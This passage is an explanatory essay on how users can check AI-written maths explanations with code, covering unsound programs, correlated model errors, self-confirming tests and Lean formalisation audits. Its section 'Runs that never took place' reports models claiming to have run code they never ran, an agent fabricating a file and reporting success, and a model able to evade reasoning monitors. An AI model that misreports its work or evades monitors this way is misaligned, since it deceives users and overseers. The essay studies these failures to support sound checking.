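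Suppose two buses leave together, one running every 12 minutes and the other every 18, and the question is when they will next leave together. The answer is 36 minutes, the smallest number that both 12 and 18 divide. These invented programs illustrate the classes:

| Class | What the program might do | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Library call | Runs `math.lcm(12, 18)`, which finds this number | Sound |
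| Basic operations | Uses only simple arithmetic, on a problem that needs nothing more | Sound |
| Written from scratch | Finds the greatest common divisor step by step, then divides 12 × 18 by it | Sound |
| Brute force | Tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until both 12 and 18 divide the number | Unsound |
| Disorganised | Calculates several quantities and uses only some of them | Unsound |
| No logic | Runs `return 36` | Unsound |

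The last program runs and produces the right number, but the model had already worked out or remembered the answer, so running the program doesn't test it. A user who can't read code would see the same 36 from this program as from the others.

Al-Khalili and colleagues asked five models to write programs for the harder problems in ASDiv, a collection of grade-school questions. Among all programs, whether their answers were right or wrong, the unsound share was 43% for Llama 3.1, 29% for StarCoder2, 26% for GPT-4, 14% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Qwen2.5. On the harder MATH-500, which three of the models attempted, the share of library calls fell by half, while brute force and programs with no logic roughly doubled. Many of GPT-4o-mini's no-logic programs had a solution written in the comments, which a computer ignores.

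The shares are approximate because a simple classifier sorted most of the programs, and its labels matched human judgment 81% of the time. The classifier was trained only on programs for the grade-school questions, and it was particularly poor at recognising disorganised programs.

Counting all brute force as unsound also seems harsh. The bus program tries every number in order, so the first one that works must be the smallest. For a user with a doubtful explanation, brute force may even be the best check, because it doesn't rely on the explanation's formula. It becomes unsound when the search stops early or the model treats a pattern in the results as a proof, as Gemini did with the six consecutive numbers.

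The programs with no logic are a clearer problem, but they were surprisingly accurate. On MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini got the right answer with 56.5% of its library-call programs and 56.8% of its programs with no logic. Qwen2.5 did better with no logic, getting 62.5% right compared with 48.6% for library calls. The models may have skipped the working on problems they found easy, which would raise the score for programs with no logic. A user who learned that GPT-4o-mini's answer was right could infer almost nothing about which of these two kinds of program had produced it.

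### From a right answer to a right explanation

A correct computed answer can show that some explanations are wrong. If a user follows the steps to the end and gets 600 when the correct answer is 50, at least one step is wrong. But an explanation can pass this test with two mistakes that cancel, an unproved step that happens to be true, or steps that were never used to get the answer. The experiments on filters and on self-verification measured how often a check detects wrong answers, but not how often it detects bad arguments for correct answers.

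A user who wants to apply the explanation of the bus problem to other timetables should test it on other numbers. When the intervals are changed to 12 and 20 minutes, the sound programs give 60, but a program that only returns 36 still gives 36. A user who compares this answer with a written-out timetable will see that it is wrong.

Changing the numbers can expose a memorised answer or a faulty rule, but it can't supply a missing proof. For the lame king, trying many paths would never show why 44 squares are impossible. The user would have to ask for that reason separately and check each part of it, such as whether every move changes the column and whether the even columns have 21 squares in total. A non-expert can check both by looking at the board.

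## When the code and the explanation agree and both are wrong

When one model writes both an explanation and the code that checks it, the same mistake can end up in both. The code's output then matches the explanation, and the user sees the check pass despite the mistake. Misreading the question is a common source of these errors. When GPT-5-nano solved AIME problems with SymCode, which has a computer do the arithmetic, misreadings made up more than half of its remaining errors.

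### How a wrong explanation passes

The examples below are invented and small enough to follow by hand. A current model would rarely get any of them wrong, but the same mistakes can happen in longer problems where they are harder to see.

A tenant pays 1,000 dollars a month, and the rent rises by 10% every two years. What will it be after four years? The model misreads "every two years" as "every year", explains that the rent will be 1,464.10 dollars, and offers this check:

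```python
rent = 1000
for year in range(4):
    rent = rent * 1.10
print(rent)
```

The code prints 1464.1 after rounding. The correct answer is 1,210 dollars because the rent rises only twice, but the model misread the question and wrote code that repeats the mistake.

Code can also assume the formula it should test. Someone drives 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. The model explains that the average speed is halfway between the two, 45 km/h, and checks it:

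```python
distance = 120
hours = distance / ((30 + 60) / 2)
print(distance / hours)
```

The program cannot test the explanation's answer of 45 km/h because it uses that answer to calculate the travel time. It then divides the distance by that time, which looks like a real test because that is the right way to find an average speed, but the result can only be 45 again. The 120 km trip actually takes two hours out and one hour back, so the average is 120/3 = 40 km/h.

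Sometimes the code tests the claim correctly, but the model runs it only on easy cases. The claim that the square root of x² is always x passes for 1, 2 and 10 but fails for −3, because (−3)² is 9 and the square root of 9 is 3.

A wrong convention can be harder to spot because the arithmetic is correct. A student takes three measurements, 2, 4 and 6, and wants to estimate how much such measurements vary in general. The model defines the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which gives 1.63. The `std` function in NumPy, a numerical library for Python, uses the same convention by default and also gives 1.63. For a sample like this one, statistics courses usually divide the sum of the squared distances by one less than the number of measurements, which gives a standard deviation of 2.

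A loose tolerance can hide a real difference. Suppose a model claims that a 2% price rise followed by a 2% cut brings a price back to where it started. A price of 100 dollars goes up to 102 and then down to 99.96. If the code accepts anything within 10 cents of 100, the claim passes. The four-cent loss is easy to mistake for rounding, but after a hundred such rises and cuts the price would be about 96 dollars.

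Finally, the model may report a run that never took place. Suppose it claims that 2ⁿ − 1 is prime whenever n is prime, and lists 3, 7, 31 and 127 for n = 2, 3, 5 and 7. The user asks for a test at n = 11. The model writes a correct program to search for factors of 2,047 but, without running it, reports that it found none. A real run would have found 23, because 23 × 89 = 2,047.

### Separately written programs that fail together

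One defence is to have someone else write the check. Engineers of safety-critical systems had a similar idea in the 1970s, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair of versions fails together on one input in a million.

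In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

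Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teaching does not explain the pattern.

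Some of the shared faults were mathematical. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers may make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had helped to debug. They also suggested that testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones. If so, the errors that remain in a well-tested program, or perhaps a well-trained model, are the ones a second version is most likely to repeat.

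In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Twenty-seven of these made no mistakes on a million further inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

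Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common shared mistake was again geometrical. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes *through* all three points, which has a radius of 13, so they would wrongly conclude that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

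Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But part of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. A vote of three could still fail up to 419 times when enough of its programs shared a mistake.

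### Models that give the same wrong answer

Most users will ask a second chatbot instead of collecting 48 programs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models agree when both get a multiple-choice question wrong:

| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 60% | 42% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 13% |

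Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Strong models are less likely to be wrong, but when two of them are, their agreement is especially misleading.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, they are counted as sharing an error. Multiple-choice questions also give every model the same tempting wrong options, which open questions do not.

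Asking more models may not help either when a wrong option is tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In an extreme case from *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models answered one question with the same wrong choice out of nine.

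Failures in AI-written programs are also correlated, even though the models aren't choosing from a list of answers. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. Among programs that passed basic tests, average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for a majority vote of five, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

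Changing the prompt made little difference. Voting among programs written with one kind of prompt achieved 42% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for a mix of plain, step-by-step and "creative" prompts. A user who asks the same chatbot to "try a different approach" may therefore get code that looks different but fails in the same place. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest value a problem allows.

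### Tests that accept the bug

Software developers often ask a model to write a program and then tests for it, much as a user might ask for an explanation and then a check. A model that has written a faulty program may then list the faulty output as the expected result in its tests.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) compared tests that a model wrote in the same session as a faulty program with tests it wrote in a fresh session, where it saw only the task description. They used five models and three collections of Python tasks, kept only programs that ran but gave some wrong outputs, and chose the faults that were hardest to expose. Tests written in the same session caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh session, and all five models did better in the fresh session.

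Once a model could see the program, it made little use of the description. Showing it the description along with the program raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the program alone. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests didn't help much either. Models wrote better tests from a deliberately vague task description alone than from a full description accompanied by the faulty program.

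The tests written from the description alone often had fewer inputs that made the faulty program go wrong. They still caught more faults, which suggests that their expected outputs were more accurate. So a user's check can have well-chosen inputs and still be worthless if the model also supplies the expected outputs.

Tests can even depend on a bug to pass. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in real changes to three large software projects, SciPy, pandas and Qiskit, and had a model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

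The procedure made this outcome likely because the model kept revising each test until it passed on the faulty code. The few tests that exposed a fault never passed, and existing tools would have discarded them. The danger is still realistic for a user whose chatbot keeps "fixing" a check until it agrees with a wrong explanation. If the user later receives a correct explanation, it will fail the old check.

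*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that the expected outputs in AI-written tests mainly reflected what a program did, whether or not that was right. Models seem to do better when they never see the program. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected outputs for ten real bugs from plain-language requirements, and these matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program under test. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) warns that a person still needs to check the expected outputs, even when the model has a written description of the intended behaviour.

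### Asking a second model to read the explanation

A user could skip the code and ask another model to look for mistakes in the prose. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this approach in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*. They showed six models worked solutions that contained a mistake and asked for the first wrong step. In some runs the model also received a correct reference solution, which a non-expert would not normally have.

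| Model | Grade-school problems, without → with reference | Harder problems, without → with reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% → 63.6% | 39.3% → 43.7% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% → 64.1% | 42.5% → 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% → 62.4% | 24.1% → 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% → 30.4% | 21.9% → 28.5% |
| Random guess | 18.3% | 9.5% |

Even when given the correct solution, the models missed the faulty step in over a third of the grade-school problems and about half or more of the harder ones. One difficulty was that the reference solution may use a different method, so its steps don't match those of the wrong solution. Most models did better when Srivatsa and colleagues first had the model rewrite the reference to follow the wrong solution's method, with GPT-4o reaching 49.4% on the harder problems.

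A model's ability to solve a problem had little relation to its ability to find the mistake in a solution. Qwen2.5-72B-Math was good at solving the problems but poor at finding the mistakes. When it tried to correct a solution, it often left the original mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the right final answer. A user who gives a model the right answer and asks for a corrected explanation could get one with the same flaws.

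These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones, which would very likely score higher. Every solution contained a mistake, so the experiment could not measure how often a model would object to a correct explanation. Finding the exact step where a solution goes wrong is also harder than noticing that something is wrong.

Better models will not necessarily solve the problem of shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also marked right answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

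### Runs that never took place

In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, o3 gave a user a number it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error.

Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in the smaller o3-mini. They asked it for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written, which it could not do. They report that models given such requests sometimes claim to have done the work anyway, and that the written reasoning often shows the deception is intentional.

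A model with real tools can also fabricate a result when one of them fails. In an example from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), an agent finds that its download tool is not working, so it makes up the file's contents, saves them on the computer and reports success. This is harder to catch than a false claim in a chat, because a user who looks for the file will find one.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. In its later safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but warns that it could evade monitors that read its written reasoning. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them.

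None of this work measures how often current chatbots claim to have run code they never ran when checking mathematics. A chatbot could mislead a user just as much by not reporting that a run failed. If the program could not load the data or library it needed and the model fell back on its own reasoning, an answer that omits this looks the same as one backed by a successful check.

### Which remedies catch which mistakes

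No single remedy catches all six invented mistakes. The table shows what each would probably do.

| Remedy | Rent | Average speed | Square root | Standard deviation | 2% up and down | 2,047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a second route | No | Yes | No | No | If exact | If really run |
| Start from the question in a fresh session | Maybe | Probably | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | If really run |
| Choose the inputs | No | With extreme speeds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
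| Write down the expected output first | Yes | Yes | With a negative number | With a known example | Yes | No |
| Try a false version | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Run the code yourself | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Using a fresh session has the best evidence behind it. The user pastes the original question, but not the explanation, into a new chat and asks for code that answers it. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, working from the description alone in a new session raised the share of faults caught from 14% to 25%. The faults were deliberately difficult, but three quarters of them were still missed. The experiment concerned tests of programs, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on mathematical explanations.

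Using a different model should help further, judging by Nogueira and colleagues' simulated votes. But the wording that misled one model may mislead another, and the user still has to notice that 1,210 and 1,464.10 differ and work out which is right. Rereading the question alongside both answers makes that easier.

A *second route* means calculating the same quantity without using the explanation's formula. Adding up the hours of the car trip gives 40 km/h, which shows that 45 is wrong. For the rent, though, a model that has misread the question could replace the loop with 1,000 × 1.1⁴ and get 1,464.10 again. The second route has to start from the question, and even then it can reflect the same gap in understanding, as when programs in three languages all used the wrong circle. The case for this remedy rests on reasoning, not on direct measurement of how well it works for users.

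*Choosing the inputs* is easy even for someone who can't read code. A 50% rise followed by a 50% cut takes a price from 100 dollars to 150 and then to 75, far outside any sensible tolerance. Extreme values can also expose the error in the speed formula. If the driver goes out at 1 km/h and returns at 1,000 km/h, the code gives an average of 500.5 km/h for a trip whose first half takes 60 hours. But no input will make the rent code's output differ from the explanation's answer, because both are based on the same misreading.

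There is little evidence on whether people can choose inputs that reveal errors. In Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment, the two programmers who wrote their own tests missed the bug. The non-programmers who judged database outputs well had a system that found revealing inputs for them.

*Writing down the expected output first* lets the user check the code against their own reading of the question. Before running the code, the tenant can work out that the rent after two years should be 1,100 dollars. The code gives 1,210, so something is wrong. For the standard deviation, the student could use the answer to a worked example from the course. Writing the number down beforehand matters because it is easy to look at a plausible output and decide that it was what one expected.

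This remedy works only if the user can work out the correct output for at least one case. In a study by Fakhoury and colleagues, programmers sometimes got the expected outputs wrong, and supplying them did not clearly help. A non-expert should probably pick a case so simple that the answer is obvious, even though such cases reveal fewer mistakes.

To try a *false version*, the user changes the claim to something known to be wrong and runs the same check. Replacing `(30 + 60) / 2` with 50 in the speed code makes it print 50. The code prints whatever speed it is given, so its earlier output of 45 was not evidence that 45 was correct. The price check is also unreliable, because it still passes when the claimed final price is changed to a false value of 100.05 dollars.

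Programmers use the same idea, called *mutation testing*, to judge their tests. They make small changes to a program and count how many the tests catch. The test suites in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment caught 86% of such changes on average. Nobody appears to have tried this with people checking AI explanations, and a check can catch such changes even when the code is wrong. If someone changes the claimed rent to 1,500 dollars, a comparison with the code's output will correctly fail, although the code is still based on a misreading of the question.

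*Running the code yourself* catches invented output. The user can copy the program into a free online Python page and press a button, without knowing how to read code. For 2,047, the page would print 23, which settles the question. If the chatbot has a code interpreter and keeps a record of what it ran, opening that record may be enough. No experiment seems to have measured how many errors users catch this way. Running the code is certain to help only when the model didn't run it or misreported the result, since a program based on a misreading of the rent will give 1,464.10 on any computer.

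## Audits that test formal mathematical statements with numbers

Mathematicians who use AI to translate theorems into Lean have a similar problem, because Lean checks the proof of whatever statement the code contains, which may not be the one they meant. Researchers call a translation *faithful* if it keeps the meaning, and they often ask a second AI model to judge whether it does. Mei and Douglas added numerical tests to such judgments and counted the errors in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026). This appears to be the most direct measurement of what numerical tests add to an AI's judgment, but experts ran the study, and it tested single statements instead of whole explanations.

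Unfaithful translations have been common. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 400 statements from four graduate textbooks, with access to Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 89.5% of the results as well-formed code, but only 60.5% also satisfied two AI judges. Human reviewers reached a majority verdict on 114 of the translations the judges rejected, and confirmed that 95 of them did not match the original statements.

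One of those statements is about a set of matrices (grids of numbers) that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each. Such a set must contain the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. But when a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library uses the zero matrix as its inverse. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity. The Lean statement is false, although it reads much like the textbook's. The two AI judges gave it 10 and 6 out of 10, and three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

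### The three checks

Mei and Douglas are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), an online handbook of formulas from the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. They run three checks on each Lean statement and accept it only if none of them finds a problem.

In the *semantic check*, GPT-5.5 compares the Lean statement with the handbook's. Separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean code into plain English, and GPT-5.5 compares this *back-translation* with the handbook. For example, the rule Γ(z)Γ(1 − z) = π/sin(πz) holds only when z is not an integer. If the Lean version lacks that condition, the back-translation should lack it too. Gemini receives the code without its comments, because a comment may describe what the code should do instead of what it does.

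The *numerical check* turns the Lean statement into a Python calculation, picks points where the statement should hold, and compares the two sides. Each Lean definition is linked to the Python function that computes it. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (2022) had already used a similar idea, translating the handbook's formulas for two computer algebra systems to test them against each other. One handbook equation set the function θ₄ equal to an infinite sum, but at one test point the sum is 1.5982 and θ₄ is 0.3972. A related function, θ₂, matches the sum to about 25 decimal places. The DLMF committee confirmed the misprint and corrected it.

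The *vacuity check* looks for theorems that Lean accepts only because their assumptions contradict each other. An invented example is "if x is greater than 3 and less than 2, then x = 100". No number meets both conditions, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem has a valid proof. The check replaces "x = 100" with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The check also flags statements that Lean's simplest proof methods can settle immediately.

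*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a faulty Lean version of an olympiad problem about an endlessly repeating word with a given shortest period. The Lean version apparently ruled out all smaller periods, including 0. Shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so no word could meet this condition, and a model could prove anything from it.

### Fewer accepted errors, more false alarms

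Mei and Douglas tested the combined method on three collections of translations labeled correct or wrong, and compared it with using GPT-5.5 as the only judge.

| Statements | Method | Wrong among those accepted | Labelled correct but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 471 handbook formulas | Combined | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 45.1% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 17.6% |
| 351 graduate textbook statements | Combined | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 38.4% |
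| | GPT-5.5 alone | 10 of 227 (4.4%) | 11.4% |
| 367 undergraduate problems | Combined | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 14.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 26 of 176 (14.8%) | 8.0% |

The combined method had the lowest accepted-error rate on all three, but it also flagged many more statements labeled "correct". If 2% of the handbook formulas had been wrong instead of 61%, the combined method would, at the same rates, have raised about 22 false alarms for every error it caught, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.5 alone.

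The handbook result also makes the combined method look better than it is, because 100 of the 289 wrong statements came from the project's own log of corrected errors, and the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of those. The published counts imply that the combined method caught all 100, while GPT-5.5 missed at least 15. On 184 other wrong statements, most of them planted, the combined method missed five and GPT-5.5 missed eight.

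For the graduate textbook statements, the labels are scores from GPT-5.2, so "correct" means only that an older AI judge approved the translation. Experts reviewed the flags on these "correct" statements and found only 35 false alarms. Counting the other flags as real defects would lower the false-alarm rate from 38.4% to about 19%.

The undergraduate problems probably give the fairest comparison, because their labels come from a separate audit, *Ground False*. It found that 204 of the 367 Lean statements were unfaithful and that 104 of those were mathematically false.

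### What the numerical check contributed

In Mei and Douglas's audit of the undergraduate problems, most of the improvement came from the extra AI reading, the semantic check. It flagged 183 of the wrong statements, and all three checks together flagged 186. The numerical check flagged 85 statements, all of them wrong, but the semantic check also flagged nearly all of these.

The numerical check was far more useful on the graduate textbook statements, where it flagged 76. GPT-5.2 had labelled 41 of these correct, but all 41 had real defects. In most cases, the Lean version copied a defect in the textbook statement. The experts counted 37 source defects and 8 translation defects among the 41, so some statements apparently had both. The semantic check found only 12 source defects in the whole collection. A judge that compares two texts can easily miss a false claim that appears in both, but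 a calculation can show that the claim is false.

The two checks differed in the same way on seven misprinted handbook equations and their corrected versions. The numerical check flagged five misprints and no corrections. Back-translation flagged six misprints but also all seven corrections, perhaps because the corrections no longer matched the printed page.

A fourth collection, with 621 statements from research projects, produced only 12 numerical flags. Mei and Douglas report real defects in eight of these, although their table lists seven. The other four were false alarms caused by faulty links between the Lean definitions and the Python code. A hypothetical link that computed natural logarithms in base 10, for example, would make a true formula fail.

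The 609 unflagged statements may not all have passed a test, because the check cannot handle definitions, limits or infinite sums, among other things. Mei and Douglas do not report how many statements it could evaluate. Even when it runs, it can miss isolated points where a statement fails. It will also pass a Lean statement that covers only positive numbers when the textbook's covers all numbers, because the two agree at every value it tries. Of 160 errors planted in handbook formulas, the numerical check caught 111 and GPT-5.5 caught 155.

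Mei and Douglas call the numerical check mechanical, but their cost table shows that it made 3,961 calls to AI models for 1,539 statements. AI therefore seems to have helped set up the tests and could have introduced mistakes. Per statement, the check cost about 20 cents and took 77 seconds.

### A false bound that every AI judge accepted

One defective textbook statement is simple enough to test by hand. It concerns Taylor polynomials, which approximate a function near zero by adding up powers of z. For any suitably smooth function f with f(0) ≠ 0, it claims that a single constant C satisfies

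|1 − (1 + a₁z + a₂z² + … + aₘzᵐ)| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z of size at most 1. The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on come from the Taylor series of f, divided by f(0).

The numerical check found a counterexample, f(z) = eᶻ, whose series begins 1 + z + z²/2. With m = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)| = |z|, so the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|².

| z | Left side | z² | C must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
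| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

A single test at z = 0.1 can't refute the claim, because C = 10 works there. In the sweep, C has to be ten times larger at each step, which suggests that no constant works. But some C is large enough for any finite list of points, so proving the claim false requires algebra. Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches zero.

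A user who began with the simplest cases would have seen them all pass, because the left side is zero for every function when m = 0 and for every m when the function is constant. The claim would be true if f(z)/f(0) replaced the first 1.

GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and the other judges in the comparison all accepted the Lean version. The experiment asked them to assess whether it was a faithful translation, which it was. GPT-5.5 might well have found the counterexample if asked whether the claim was true, but Mei and Douglas do not report trying that. Their results therefore can't show whether numerical tests catch false claims better than an AI that is looking for them.

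### A theorem with impossible assumptions

The second example comes from the handbook's entry on the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. The entry covers the complex numbers z = x + iy, with x and y positive, where C(z) = 0. It lists these zeros by distance from 0 and gives approximate formulas for the later ones. The Lean version instead assumed a complete list of the zeros in order of increasing x.

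A complete list of the zeros cannot be ordered by increasing x, although the change looks harmless in the handbook's own table. The first three zeros in *§7.13 Zeros* are about 1.744 + 0.306i, 2.651 + 0.253i and 3.320 + 0.224i, and x increases each time. By the rules in DLMF's *§7.4 Symmetry*, swapping x and y gives another zero, so a complete list must also include 0.306 + 1.744i, 0.253 + 2.651i, 0.224 + 3.320i and so on. In these zeros x shrinks towards zero, so whichever zero is listed first, another has a smaller x.

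Restoring the handbook's order alone would not fix this. A zero and its swapped partner are equally far from 0, so a list with strictly increasing distances cannot contain both. A correct version would also have to leave out the swapped zeros, for example by requiring x to be greater than y.

Lean accepted a proof of the faulty theorem, and all the AI judges accepted the translation. The numerical check had nothing to evaluate, because no list of zeros meets the theorem's assumptions. Mei and Douglas report that only the vacuity check caught the error. They built that check because someone reviewing the proof had already found the contradiction, so this was not a blind test.

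The vacuity check performed poorly overall. It flagged none of the 20 planted errors that involved impossible assumptions, while back-translation caught all 20. Its main test needs a finished proof, which the planted statements probably lacked. In the other three collections, 21 of its 26 flags on supposedly correct statements were false alarms.

### Using these checks without an expert

A user can apply the same numerical check by asking for code that tests the claim itself. If the claim includes an unspecified constant, the code should compute how large the constant has to be at a range of points, including extreme ones.

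The user can also check for impossible assumptions by asking for one concrete example that satisfies all of them. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), which presents a research proof that AI agents wrote in Lean, names vacuity as the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out. It proposes constructing examples to guard against definitions that no object can meet. For the Fresnel theorem, a user could ask which zero comes first in the list and whether any other has a smaller x.

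Interpreting the flags is much harder. In Mei and Douglas's audits, experts decided which flags pointed to real defects, and a non-expert would have to rely on the same AI or another one. Most objections to newer models' translations may be mistaken. In a later version of their work, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 that Lean had accepted as well-formed, but newer AI models reviewed these and classified only four as translation errors. In one case, the two models had produced identical Lean statements, and GPT-5.2 graded one 10 and the other 2.

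A model may also correct a mistake in a statement while translating it. *FaithformBench* (2026) points out that tests of AI translation typically assume the original statement is correct, so they cannot show whether a translation preserves errors. According to one textbook statement in Zhang and colleagues' collection, rotating an arrow by an angle θ leaves an angle of θ between its old and new positions. This is false at 270 degrees, where the two positions are only 90 degrees apart. GPT-6 Astra translated the false statement literally, while Opus 5.5 repaired it, along with three others. A user who asked for a Lean check of such a claim could receive a valid proof of the repaired version and conclude that the original was right.

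## What a proof assistant certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, it has checked one formal statement. The accompanying explanation may make other claims and use other arguments, which Lean has not checked. A user told that something was "checked in Lean" needs to know which statement the code proves and how that statement relates to what the explanation claims.

### A statement, its proof and the verdict

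This is a complete theorem for Lean with its mathematics library loaded:

```lean
theorem square_of_sum (a b : ℤ) :
    (a + b)^2 = a^2 + 2*a*b + b^2 := by
  ring
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces a and b as whole numbers, which Lean writes as ℤ. The statement is the equation on the second line. The proof is the word `ring`, which runs a program for proving algebraic identities.

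The program `ring` writes out a detailed proof, and the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, checks that every step follows from Lean's rules. If `ring` had a bug and produced a bad proof, the kernel should reject it. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an AI model wrote the proof.

If we delete `2*a*b`, Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but `ring` fails to prove it. Every other proof would fail too, because a = b = 1 gives 4 on the left and 2 on the right. So "Lean accepts it" can mean that the statement is well-formed or that the kernel accepted a proof of it, and only the second is evidence that the statement is true.

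An author can also leave a proof blank by writing `sorry`, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* does when it introduces a theorem that 2 = 2. Lean accepts the file with a warning that is easy to miss in a long output.

Most serious proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, its main library. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors.

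### Does the statement match the claim?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, responded in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with four questions to ask about such code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
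3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

His example for the first question is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. This version, with the letters changed, looks right:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The Lean statement reads "for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ is not zⁿ". This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A user who can't read Lean could discover this by trying small values, as long as they include 0. A Python loop over `range(10)` would reveal the problem immediately because it starts at 0, but a loop from 1 to 10 would miss it.

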